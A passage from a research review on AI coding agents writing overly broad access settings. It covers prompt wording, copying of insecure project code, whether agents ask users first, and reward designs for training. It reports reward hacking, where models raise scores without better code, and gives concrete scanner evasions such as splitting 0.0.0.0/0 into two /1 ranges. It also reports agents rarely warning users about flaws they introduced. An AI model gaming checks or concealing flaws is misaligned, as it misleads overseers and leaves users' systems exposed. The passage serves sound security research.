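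Uncertainty alone thus gives a model little reason to choose broad access. To prefer it, the model would have to assume that nearly every request is for a demonstration, or give little weight to damage that happens after the conversation ends. A reward for working code could teach it to discount that damage. The two explanations therefore overlap, because a model without the information has to guess, and training may determine which way it guesses.

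### Does the word "production" change the choice?

If models assume that they are building a demonstration, telling them otherwise should help. The best evidence comes from the experiment by Deng and colleagues, in which adding "ready for production" to the request more than halved the share of runs that brought back an earlier flaw. The effect varied with the original cause of the flaw:

| Cause of the original flaw | Short request | With "ready for production" |
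|---|---|---|
| A design meant for a demonstration | 31.0% | 11.9% |
| A security rule the request didn't mention | 24.2% | 6.1% |
| A fix that weakened a check | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| An insecure instruction | 8.3% | 25.0% |

The last row is based on only 12 runs for each wording, so the increase amounts to two extra runs.

Designs meant for demonstrations caused 174 of the 1,186 flaws that Deng and colleagues found in deployed applications. In one application that was online, the agent had stored users' sign-in tokens in the browser in base64, which anyone can decode, and had noted in a comment that this was for a demo.

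The production wording clearly helped with such designs, but it helped at least as much with rules that the request had left out. It may therefore have made the agent more careful in general, rather than correcting a wrong assumption about the deployment. But asking for well-structured code had little effect, so the agent did not respond equally to every request for quality. All these flaws were in applications, and few involved access settings.

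Nobody seems to have tested the opposite wording, such as "this is only a prototype". The closest test is in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026), where coercive or urgent prompts produced code with more security warnings than neutral prompts did on a set of programming problems. That code was also correct less often, so the pressure may have made it worse in general.

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study from the compliance company Vanta, had three Claude models each do four tasks twice, once from a neutral request and once with an added sentence. The sentence said that the data was sensitive and that the work was subject to SOC 2, a common auditing standard for companies that handle customer data, but it named no particular safeguard. The models met 47% to 88% of the study's requirements with the neutral requests and 86% to 100% with the added sentence.

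In the neutral versions, one upload service had Flask's debug mode on, two let anyone download other people's documents, and one of those two also returned every stored name and email address. None of these faults appeared when the request included the added sentence. However, the sentence gave the model both a fact about the data and a standard to meet, so it isn't clear which helped. Each model did each task only once per wording, so small differences mean little.

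Claude Opus 5 included an explicit assumption about the deployment in one of the database modules, written in Terraform, where the environment setting defaulted to `dev`. Unless the user changed it to production, deleting the database would discard its data without a final backup. A user who ran the file unchanged would get the less protected database, even for a live service. The study also notes that every model worked in an empty folder, which may itself suggest a demonstration, but it didn't test that possibility.

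The Vanta study checked its database modules for network rules open to every address and reported none. One module even rejected `0.0.0.0/0` in its list of permitted addresses. The models could leave the address for the user to fill in, so lacking a fact doesn't force a model to open access.

### Vague requests and open conflicts

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, compared missing information with an open conflict between function and security. Their benchmark has 2,700 test cases in nine programming languages, divided equally among three situations:

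- The requirements are vague, as in "implement a login API", which says nothing about how to protect passwords.
- The request leaves out the deployment, as when it asks for a file upload service without saying whether the public can reach it.
- The requested function conflicts with good practice, for example because it involves turning off certificate validation or storing credentials locally.

The cases come in pairs, in which one prompt creates the risk and the other asks for the same function with security guidance. Eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every prompt five times. Experts then judged each answer with the help of code analysers and GPT-5.

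Without the guidance, every model wrote vulnerable code in more than 56% of cases on average. The rate was 66% for vague requirements and 52% for open conflicts. The three groups are equal in size and vague requirements had the highest rate, so the rate for missing deployment details must be between 50% and 66%.

Models did better on requests that forced them to choose between function and security than on vague requests, where they could have written code that was both useful and secure. This counts against the claim that models simply put function first, because if that were true, they should have done worst when forced to choose. Ma and colleagues suggest that an explicit trade-off makes models more cautious. That is plausible, because a request to turn off certificate validation makes the danger explicit, while a model asked for a login API has to identify the dangers itself.

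The conflict cases also support a weaker version of the claim, that models may favour function over security when the two openly conflict, even if most of the faults in vague requests have another cause. The vulnerability rate in these cases is still high, at 52%. Security guidance also helped least in this group, with a net benefit of 12 percentage points, and as many as 19% of answers went from secure to vulnerable when the prompt included it.

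Weaknesses in the comparison limit both conclusions. The three groups of requests cover different tasks, and a vague request for a whole user management system leaves more room for mistakes than a request about one setting. The guidance also differed, because Ma and colleagues gave general advice for vague requirements but reworded the specification itself for conflicts. In their published example, even the prompt without the guidance includes "please ensure that the code is secure", so it doesn't measure a default. The results also cover vulnerable code of every kind, not just access settings.

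### Giving the model the requirements

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) distinguishes between a model that can't implement a protection and one that was never told the protection was required. Farinha gave a coding agent a tool that selected, from a catalogue of security requirements, those that seemed to apply to each task. The tool received only the task's text, not the tests, and returned no code. On 59 Python tasks, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% without the tool to 78.0% with it. The model was the same in both cases, so it could already write many of the protections it had left out.

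The stricter code also failed more often. The share of programs that passed every functional test fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. In a second test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 web applications both with and without the requirements. With them, 18 of the 21 working applications resisted every attack, compared with 17 of 26 without them, so the number that were both working and secure rose by only one.

Some of these failures occurred because the model lacked information about what the rest of the system would send. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. Another didn't start because the secret supplied by the benchmark was too short. Telling a model to be strict doesn't give it this information. A network rule would have the same problem, because a model told to restrict access still needs the right address.

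Farinha's catalogue also depends on information that a short request lacks. Organisations using it must rate each application by its exposure, the sensitivity of its data and the impact of a failure, and higher ratings lead to stricter requirements. The benchmark tasks had no ratings, so Farinha assigned them all the middle level. He wrote the catalogue himself, used one model per experiment and generated each program once, so the gain may differ in size elsewhere.

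### What agents take from existing code

An agent working in an existing project can fill some gaps by looking at how the project does things, but that helps only if the existing code is sound. In the ETH Zurich study *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in the security of the surrounding code.

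The first set of 96 tasks asked for a new web application in a folder next to up to five finished ones. The new application didn't depend on its neighbours, and the prompt didn't mention them. GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did every task three times. Compared with an empty project, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points.

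The effect was much larger in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent had to rewrite a removed piece of code where a known memory error had once occurred. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary check in the secure version of the task and lacked it in the insecure version. Across five agents, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. These tasks have no neutral version, so the gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. It may be larger than in the web tasks because the agents had to read the surrounding code to complete the tasks.

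Flaws in neighbouring code had a small and inconsistent effect on the agents' code when they were of a kind that couldn't occur in the new application. Telling agents to follow the project's style strengthened the influence of both good and bad examples. A warning not to copy bugs and a general reminder about security each weakened this influence but didn't remove it. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in the secure C and C++ projects and 68% of the time in the insecure ones.

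Sun and colleagues then questioned three agents about the vulnerable C and C++ code they had written in the insecure projects. The agents identified the relevant flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked whether the code contained any bugs. When asked separately why they had written it that way, they attributed the choice to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. An agent's explanation after the fact may not be the real cause, but the experiment itself shows that the surrounding code made a difference. The agents seldom warned the user about the flaw when they delivered the work. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of vulnerable cases, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three in none.

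These were coding flaws, so the percentages don't carry over to configurations, but the tendency to use nearby code as a template probably does. If every database in a project accepts connections from `0.0.0.0/0`, an agent that adds another database may well copy the rule.

Copying could do harm even in a project that contains no mistakes, because a network rule, unlike a missing memory check, can be right in one place and wrong in another. A public load balancer should accept traffic from any address (`0.0.0.0/0`), but an agent that copies that rule to the database behind the load balancer makes the database's configuration too permissive. But existing files also contain facts that a short request omits. If another rule already lists the office's addresses, the agent can reuse them to write a narrow rule without asking anyone.

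### Whether agents ask before they choose

No published test seems to measure whether agents ask who should have access before they write an access setting. The closest is *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 69 routine operations such as deleting old branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Each request has 32 versions, which vary in how clearly they state the action and its target, and in whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared or production one.

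| Agent and model | Runs in which it asked the user |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% |

Both the model and the application around it affected the rate of questions to the user. Codex-5.1-mini's rate was three times as high in OpenAI's own Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex has an explicit way to question the user.

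Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but the danger of the operation had little effect on whether they went ahead. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones. Mentioning production therefore had much less effect here than in the experiment by Deng and colleagues. The wording may explain the difference, since "ready for production" is a standard the finished work must meet, while a production server is only the place where a command will run.

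Ji and colleagues think that agents ask questions when the target is unclear because they can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. A larger risk doesn't show the agent which fact is missing. By that reasoning, an agent might ask which of two buckets to use but not who should be able to read the bucket, because a broad access rule works without an answer.

Agents also check with the user less often when they carry out a task than when they only judge a proposed action. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether to proceed, check with the user or refuse, then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten models asked less often during the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. The two settings differ in several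 ways, and Pochampally doesn't claim to know which difference causes the drop.

In a comparison close to the question of exposure, Pochampally used pairs of situations that differed only in whether other people would see the result. This difference had almost no effect on most models' decisions. The comparison used only three basic scenarios, and the situations involved files, calendars, messages and code rather than network rules. By contrast, three models given explicit written rules about when to act made the right decision at least 97% of the time. A team may therefore get better results by writing down when an agent must ask before opening access than by relying on the agent's judgement.

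When models do ask questions, they often choose poor ones. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, while a method that compares several sample programs asks many unnecessary ones. In their Terraform test, Yang and colleagues allowed five yes-or-no questions per task, which a simulated user answered from the reference file. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose its own questions, the structure of the systems it produced matched the reference by 53.2%. The match rose to 64.7% when software generated several candidate designs and asked about the points where they differed.

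That method could easily miss a permissive default. It asks only where the candidates disagree, so if every candidate opens the database to `0.0.0.0/0`, the user isn't asked about it. The scores also measure how closely a system matches the user's intention, not how secure it is. *Curiosity by Design* (2025), which describes an assistant trained to ask questions, left for later work the question of whether the answers lead to more secure code.

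How the agent words its question probably matters too. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. An agent that asks "May I open this port to the internet?" will therefore usually get approval, even from a user who hasn't thought about it. The question "Which addresses need to connect?" takes slightly longer to answer, but the answer gives the agent the information it needs to write a narrow rule.

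## How could training shift these defaults?

Training can make a model's code safer even when the request doesn't mention security, but nobody has measured whether it makes access settings narrower. Most studies trained models on ordinary programs. The main Terraform study reports a single security score that counts opened access and missing protections together. A reward for narrow settings would probably work if the model could try again after a permission error. If it had only one attempt, a penalty on broad settings large enough to change the default would also teach it to write policies that usually fail.

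### Fine-tuning on files with warnings

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour a developer wants. In *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) did this with scripts for Ansible, Puppet and Chef, which are tools for setting up servers. They used a scanner called GLITCH to find 11,000 scripts with at least one of nine weaknesses, such as administrator rights by default or a server open to every address. GPT-4 then wrote an instruction for each script. In half of the 22,000 training examples, the model has to write a script from an instruction, and in the other half it has to mark the faults in a finished script.

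In both halves, the correct answer keeps the insecure setting and adds a comment above it. For a request to create a user on every machine, the example answer contains the password in plain text under the comment "Security smell! Hard-coded secret". Li and colleagues point out that many weaknesses, which would include a hard-coded password, can't be fixed without more information from the user. But the trained model also learned to leave open addresses unchanged. In one published answer, it sets a cache server to listen on `0.0.0.0`, directly below a comment saying not to.

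The results for CodeLlama 13B are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's warnings that were right with the share of faults it warned about. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | CodeLlama before | CodeLlama after | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking faults in finished scripts | 0.303 | 0.858 | 0.592 |
| Marking faults while writing | 0.276 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| Open addresses only, while writing | 0.267 | 0.552 | 0.744 |
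| Administrator rights only, while writing | 0.000 | 0.688 | 0.667 |

The rise from 0.303 to 0.858 therefore measures how well the model finds faults in existing files. The writing scores measure warnings about faults rather than safer settings. Because the expected answers contain the faults, a model that avoided a fault and so had nothing to warn about might have scored worse.

Li and colleagues also used a test prompt that told the model to examine the script and report weaknesses, because the untrained models rarely warned about anything when simply asked to write a script. It is unknown what the trained model does when nobody asks for a security check.

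In a further experiment, Li and colleagues trained CodeLlama only to mark faults in finished scripts. Its score on that task rose to 0.850, but its score for marking faults while writing fell slightly, from 0.276 to 0.244. This helps explain why models can criticise settings that they also write. A model can learn to spot an open address in someone else's file without becoming more likely to point it out in its own. Developers who want safer files probably have to train models to write them.

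### Changing a small part of the model

GoodVibe, a method from Thang and colleagues, trains models on secure answers. It first has the model label code snippets as secure or insecure and calculates how strongly each neuron, a single unit in a layer, affects the error. It then selects the 50 most influential neurons in each layer, groups similar ones so that they change together, and trains only those. On average, this adjusts 1.9 million numbers in models that have between 4 and 15 billion. Training so few is meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and average scores on general reasoning and coding tests fell by only about 1%.

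Thang and colleagues trained six open models on 4,656 pairs of secure and insecure programs. The test prompts did not ask for secure code, except where marked in the table.

| Version | C++ programs judged secure | Java programs judged secure |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.1% | 59.3% |
| After GoodVibe | 87.5% | 76.0% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model | 86.3% | 83.0% |
| Before training, with "write code in a secure manner" | 51.6% | 75.0% |
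| After GoodVibe, with the same instruction | 82.9% | 80.6% |

These changes in default behaviour are large, at least for C++. In Java, adding one sentence to the prompt worked about as well as the training. Training randomly chosen neurons instead of selected ones lowered GoodVibe's results by 24.0% for C++ and 14.9% for Java. If these are percentage points, more than half of the C++ gain came from training on secure examples, regardless of which neurons it changed.

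A small language model judged which programs were secure. When GPT-5.2 judged them instead, the gains were smaller, with the secure share rising from 46.1% to 75.5% in C++ and from 66.7% to 71.5% in Java. Even GPT-5.2 is an unreliable judge of source code. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that it classified only 61% of cases correctly on another set of tasks and flagged half of the secure ones as insecure.

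The main example in the GoodVibe paper also shows that a safer answer isn't always what the user asked for. The request describes a program that overflows a ten-character buffer by copying a long string into it. The trained model added a length check, which prevents the overflow the user wanted to see. A configuration model trained the same way might make a website private when the user wanted it public.

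Training pairs for configurations would also need to include the task and show both correct and incorrect uses of the same value. Unlike a buffer overflow, which is wrong almost everywhere, `0.0.0.0/0` is sometimes right. If every example containing that value were labeled "insecure", the model would learn to avoid it even on a public load balancer.

### Rewarding Terraform files that work

Jana, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *TerraFormer*, trained models specifically to write Terraform. They started from public files, had a language model repair the faulty ones, and built 152,475 training examples for writing new files. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder on these examples, they continued with reinforcement learning, using this reward:

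| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The file is invalid | 0 |
| The file is valid, but Terraform can't plan the deployment | 0.5 |
| Terraform can plan the deployment | 1, plus the share of the request's rules that the plan meets |

A language model wrote the rules to capture each request's requirements, such as a valid network or security group. A file that can be planned and meets three of four rules earns a reward of 1.75. The reward doesn't include scanner findings, but the share of Checkov rules that the files passed still rose.

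| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that meet every rule, IaC-Eval | 15.5% | 24.2% | 31.4% |
| Files that Terraform can plan, IaC-Eval | 42.6% | 57.0% | 72.9% |
| Checkov rules passed, IaC-Eval | 58.9% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Checkov rules passed, the researchers' own test | 48.2% | 58.1% | 67.0% |

This is some evidence against the idea that any reward for a working result makes configurations less secure, but it hardly tests whether such a reward favours excess access. Terraform's planning step doesn't run the application, so a policy that would block every upload can earn as much reward as one that allows everything, and training did not reward the model for using wildcards to prevent errors.

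The Checkov score is also hard to interpret. It is the average share of applicable rules that each file passes, so it counts open ports together with missing logs. A file can score well without being usable. On the researchers' own test, Mistral 7B scored 65.7%, almost as high as the trained model, though Terraform could plan only 5% of Mistral's files. Chauhan also notes that TerraFormer's checks don't include regression analysis, which would show whether a change broke something else.

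TerraFormer's training data may have contained a slight bias towards removing restrictions. About 59% of the files that Terraform could eventually plan had first needed a repair at the planning stage. The repair prompt let the language model delete whole resources and, specifically, `assume_role` blocks that could cause permission errors. Such a block makes Terraform switch to a named role, which may have fewer rights than the account it starts with. Removing it made sense on a test machine where those roles didn't exist, and doesn't always widen access. But the resulting examples could teach a model to leave the block out. Nobody has counted the wildcards and open network rules in TerraFormer's output before and after each stage of training.

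### Adding security to the reward

Other researchers have added a security term to the reward, so far for ordinary programs. The most direct version, *SecureCodeRL* (2026), lowers the reward for a program that passes its tests but triggers serious findings from the scanner Bandit. It also gives partial credit for passing some tests, because an all-or-nothing reward gives the model almost nothing to learn from when few programs pass every test.

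Including security in the reward can encourage a model to write less code. According to *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), a detector would always rate an empty program as safe, so the paper's method compares each new program's length and structure with those of the model's original answer. A program gets a high security reward only if it also stays close to that answer, and a secure but unusable program loses points.

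This safeguard, a reward for keeping the original length and structure, would work poorly for access policies. It would discourage narrowing `*` on `*`, an improvement that makes a policy longer and more detailed.

Le and colleagues based the security term on attacks instead. Their system, FALCON, has a language model write small scripts that attack the generated program, then runs them in an isolated environment. It uses fixed rules to check the record of each run for signs of harm, such as a crash or a leaked secret. FALCON also rejects attacks that fake a result, for example by replacing the function they are supposed to test.

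The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with several rewards, each based half on functional tests and half on a security measure. They then counted how many programs passed separate tests of both function and security on the first attempt.

| Security measure in the reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to the code | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| A model trained to score code security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
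| Both of the above | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON's attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Attacks and fixed rules | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Attacks and the scoring model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every version of the model improved on its own training reward. But the 3B model's performance on the separate tests eventually fell while the reward from the fixed rules or the scoring model kept rising. The model had learned to increase its reward without writing better programs. A company that trained on Checkov findings and reported only those findings could easily miss the same problem.

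Le and colleagues also warn that false alarms, by repeatedly penalising correct code, would push a model towards defensive programs that work less well. During training, they therefore lowered the security reward only when an attack caused a harmful event that the fixed rules recognised. However, this leaves flaws unpenalised if no attack exposes them.

Attacking a deployed configuration could test what its settings allow, however they are worded. A script could try to reach the database from an outside address, or to read one customer's rows while signed in as a different user. Excess IAM permissions would be harder to test this way because AWS has so many actions. For those, software could calculate what a policy allows, as Zhou and colleagues did for Cedar.

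### A penalty for excess breadth

A developer could discourage broad policies by subtracting a penalty from the ordinary reward for success:

```
reward = task success − w × excess breadth
```

Task success is 1 if the application runs and 0 if it doesn't. To keep the example simple, let excess breadth be 0 for a narrow policy and 1 for a broad one. The weight *w* sets the size of the penalty. If narrow policies pass 25% of the time and broad ones 90%, as in the earlier illustration, the average rewards are:

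```
Narrow policy:   0.25
Broad policy:    0.90 − w
```

The broad and narrow policies earn the same on average when the penalty *w* is 0.65. With a smaller penalty, the broad policy still earns more. At 0.5, for example, it averages 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the narrow policy.

Now suppose the agent can read each permission error and repair its policy until narrow policies also pass 90% of the time. The narrow policy then has an average reward of 0.90 and the broad one 0.90 − *w*, so any positive penalty favors the narrow policy. If repairs also reduce the reward, for example through a small deduction for every extra step, *w* has to exceed the average reduction.

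The penalty for drifting from the starting model also affects how far the model's default moves. The table uses the same drift penalty as the earlier calculation (*b* = 0.2) and assumes the model starts with equal shares of narrow and broad policies.

| Penalty *w* | Narrow policies after training, one attempt | Narrow policies after training, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 62% |
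| 0.3 | 15% | 82% |
| 0.65 | 50% | 96% |
| 1.0 | 85% | 99% |

When the agent gets only one attempt, raising the penalty weight *w* from 0 to 1 increases the share of narrow policies from 4% to 85% but reduces the share of applications that run from 88% to 35%. When the agent can fix its mistakes, 90% of applications run at every weight. Allowing repair therefore helps more than increasing the penalty, but it requires a training environment that enforces permissions and returns realistic errors.

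A real reward would need a better measure of breadth than 0 or 1, which treats one spare action the same as full administrator rights. The overpermissioning factor distinguishes them, but for the upload function it is 1.5 with one spare action and about 10,000 with `*`. If the penalty were proportional to the factor, a weight large enough to matter for one spare action would make the penalty for `*` thousands of times greater than the reward for success. Using the base-10 logarithm of the factor would reduce the two values to about 0.2 and 4.

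The factor ignores resources, so a model trained on it could also get a perfect score by allowing the right two actions on every bucket in the account. To prevent this, the measure would have to include resources and conditions, and each training task would need a known minimal policy for comparison.

### How models could exploit the reward

A scanner's rules describe safe access only roughly, so a model can satisfy them without restricting anything. If a rule searches for `0.0.0.0/0`, a model could write two network rules, for `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1`, which together admit every IPv4 address. It could also replace `s3:*` with a list of prefixes such as `s3:Get*` and `s3:Delete*` that covers nearly the same actions. Training that rewards passing the scan would reinforce these workarounds even if the model first wrote them by chance.

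Even in repairs made without training, removing a finding doesn't always produce a good file. *TerraProbe* (2026) reports on 96 Terraform repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The targeted Checkov finding disappeared in 83.3% of cases, but only 39.6% of the repaired files passed Terraform's planning step, and 10.4% passed a full Checkov scan. Some of the other faults may have existed before the repair. Even so, a reward based only on removing the targeted finding would have counted most of the files that failed planning as successes.

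A model can also reduce the number of findings by declaring fewer resources, as Phi-3 did in Shaw's benchmark. Rewarding low finding density instead would encourage a model to add minor resources that few scanner rules cover. Checking that every requested resource is present would help with omissions, and TerraFormer's rules do something similar. But such a check wouldn't require logs if the request didn't mention logging.

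The weights matter here too. The reward that Le and colleagues used gives half of the maximum both to a program that works but has a detected flaw and to one that fails every functional test but can't be attacked. An access policy that allows nothing resembles the second program. Under the formula above, that policy scores 0, which is more than a broad policy scores once *w* exceeds 0.9.

A serious attempt at a narrow policy might earn hardly more than an empty policy when it depends on something the model doesn't know, such as the hidden encryption permission that Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always missed. If the model had one attempt per task and faced a heavy penalty for broad permissions, training would give it almost no reason to prefer the serious attempt. If it could retry, it could get the name of the missing permission from the error.

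Policies that are too tight can also lead to broader access later, because someone has to change them to get the application running. If developers' fixes introduced a misconfiguration 38.1% of the time, as administrators' fixes did in the study that Shen and colleagues cite, a model whose narrow policies fail 75% of the time would leave about 29% of its applications misconfigured. That figure is only an illustration, since the administrators worked on other systems. But a developer who replaces a failing policy with `*` on `*` grants more access than a moderately broad policy would have. Training that scores only the first test result wouldn't penalize the model for this.

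### Measuring excess access and broken applications

A useful test has to try actions that should succeed and actions that should fail. For the upload function, it could check that:

- the function can store an encrypted file in the right bucket;
- it can't read or delete earlier uploads;
- it can't store a file in another team's bucket;
- it can't request an encryption key except through S3.

A policy of `*` on `*` passes only the first check, and an empty policy passes the other three. Averaging the four results would therefore score the empty policy at 75% and the broad one at 25%, though the empty policy is useless. Counting only policies that pass every check avoids this.

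Functional tests alone can miss a large security problem. Le and colleagues report that the coding agent OpenCode, using GPT-5.4, met the functional standard on 93.0% of a set of Python tasks but the security standard on only 28.5%. Security tests alone, however, would have missed the applications that stopped working under Farinha's stricter requirements.

Even a combined score can hide the damage. In the one-attempt example, raising *w* from 0 to 1 increases the share of policies that are narrow and working from about 1% to 21%. A developer who saw only that increase would consider the training a success, although almost two thirds of the applications no longer run. Researchers should therefore report three figures for the same tasks: the share of applications that run, the share with excess access, and the share that run without it.

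The tests should also use prompts that state only functional requirements. Some tasks should require public access, to detect a model that has learned to refuse it everywhere.

### Written rules of conduct

AI companies also write general rules for their models' behaviour and use them in training, for example by having a model grade answers against the rules. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). It mainly concerns human control over very capable AI, and Microsoft intends it to guide development from 2027 onward (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

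The rule in Microsoft's draft code of conduct that seems most relevant to permissions is that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). An agent that followed this rule would report a blocked connection instead of disabling a firewall it had no authority to change. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it couldn't have affected any model's settings by then.

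OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules. Under the September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should act within an agreed scope, limit the side effects of its actions and tell the user about them. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to stay within the scope of what it has been asked and authorised to do, and to responsibly handle the access it is given.

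These rules apply fairly clearly when an agent makes a bucket public to fix a failed upload, because the user asked only for the upload to work. They are less helpful for a request like "a database for my app", which doesn't specify who should have access. A more useful rule for this case would be that the model should grant only the access the application needs, and ask or leave a placeholder when it doesn't know who needs access.

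The placeholders in Claude Opus 4.6's AWS policies are consistent with Anthropic's stated aims, but they could also come from public examples that use them. No published experiment compares the access settings of two otherwise identical models, one trained with a general code of conduct and one without. The nearest evidence is Pochampally's test, in which three models nearly always decided correctly when they had explicit rules. But those rules were in the prompt rather than in training, and they specified exactly what to do in each kind of situation, which a general code of conduct seldom does.
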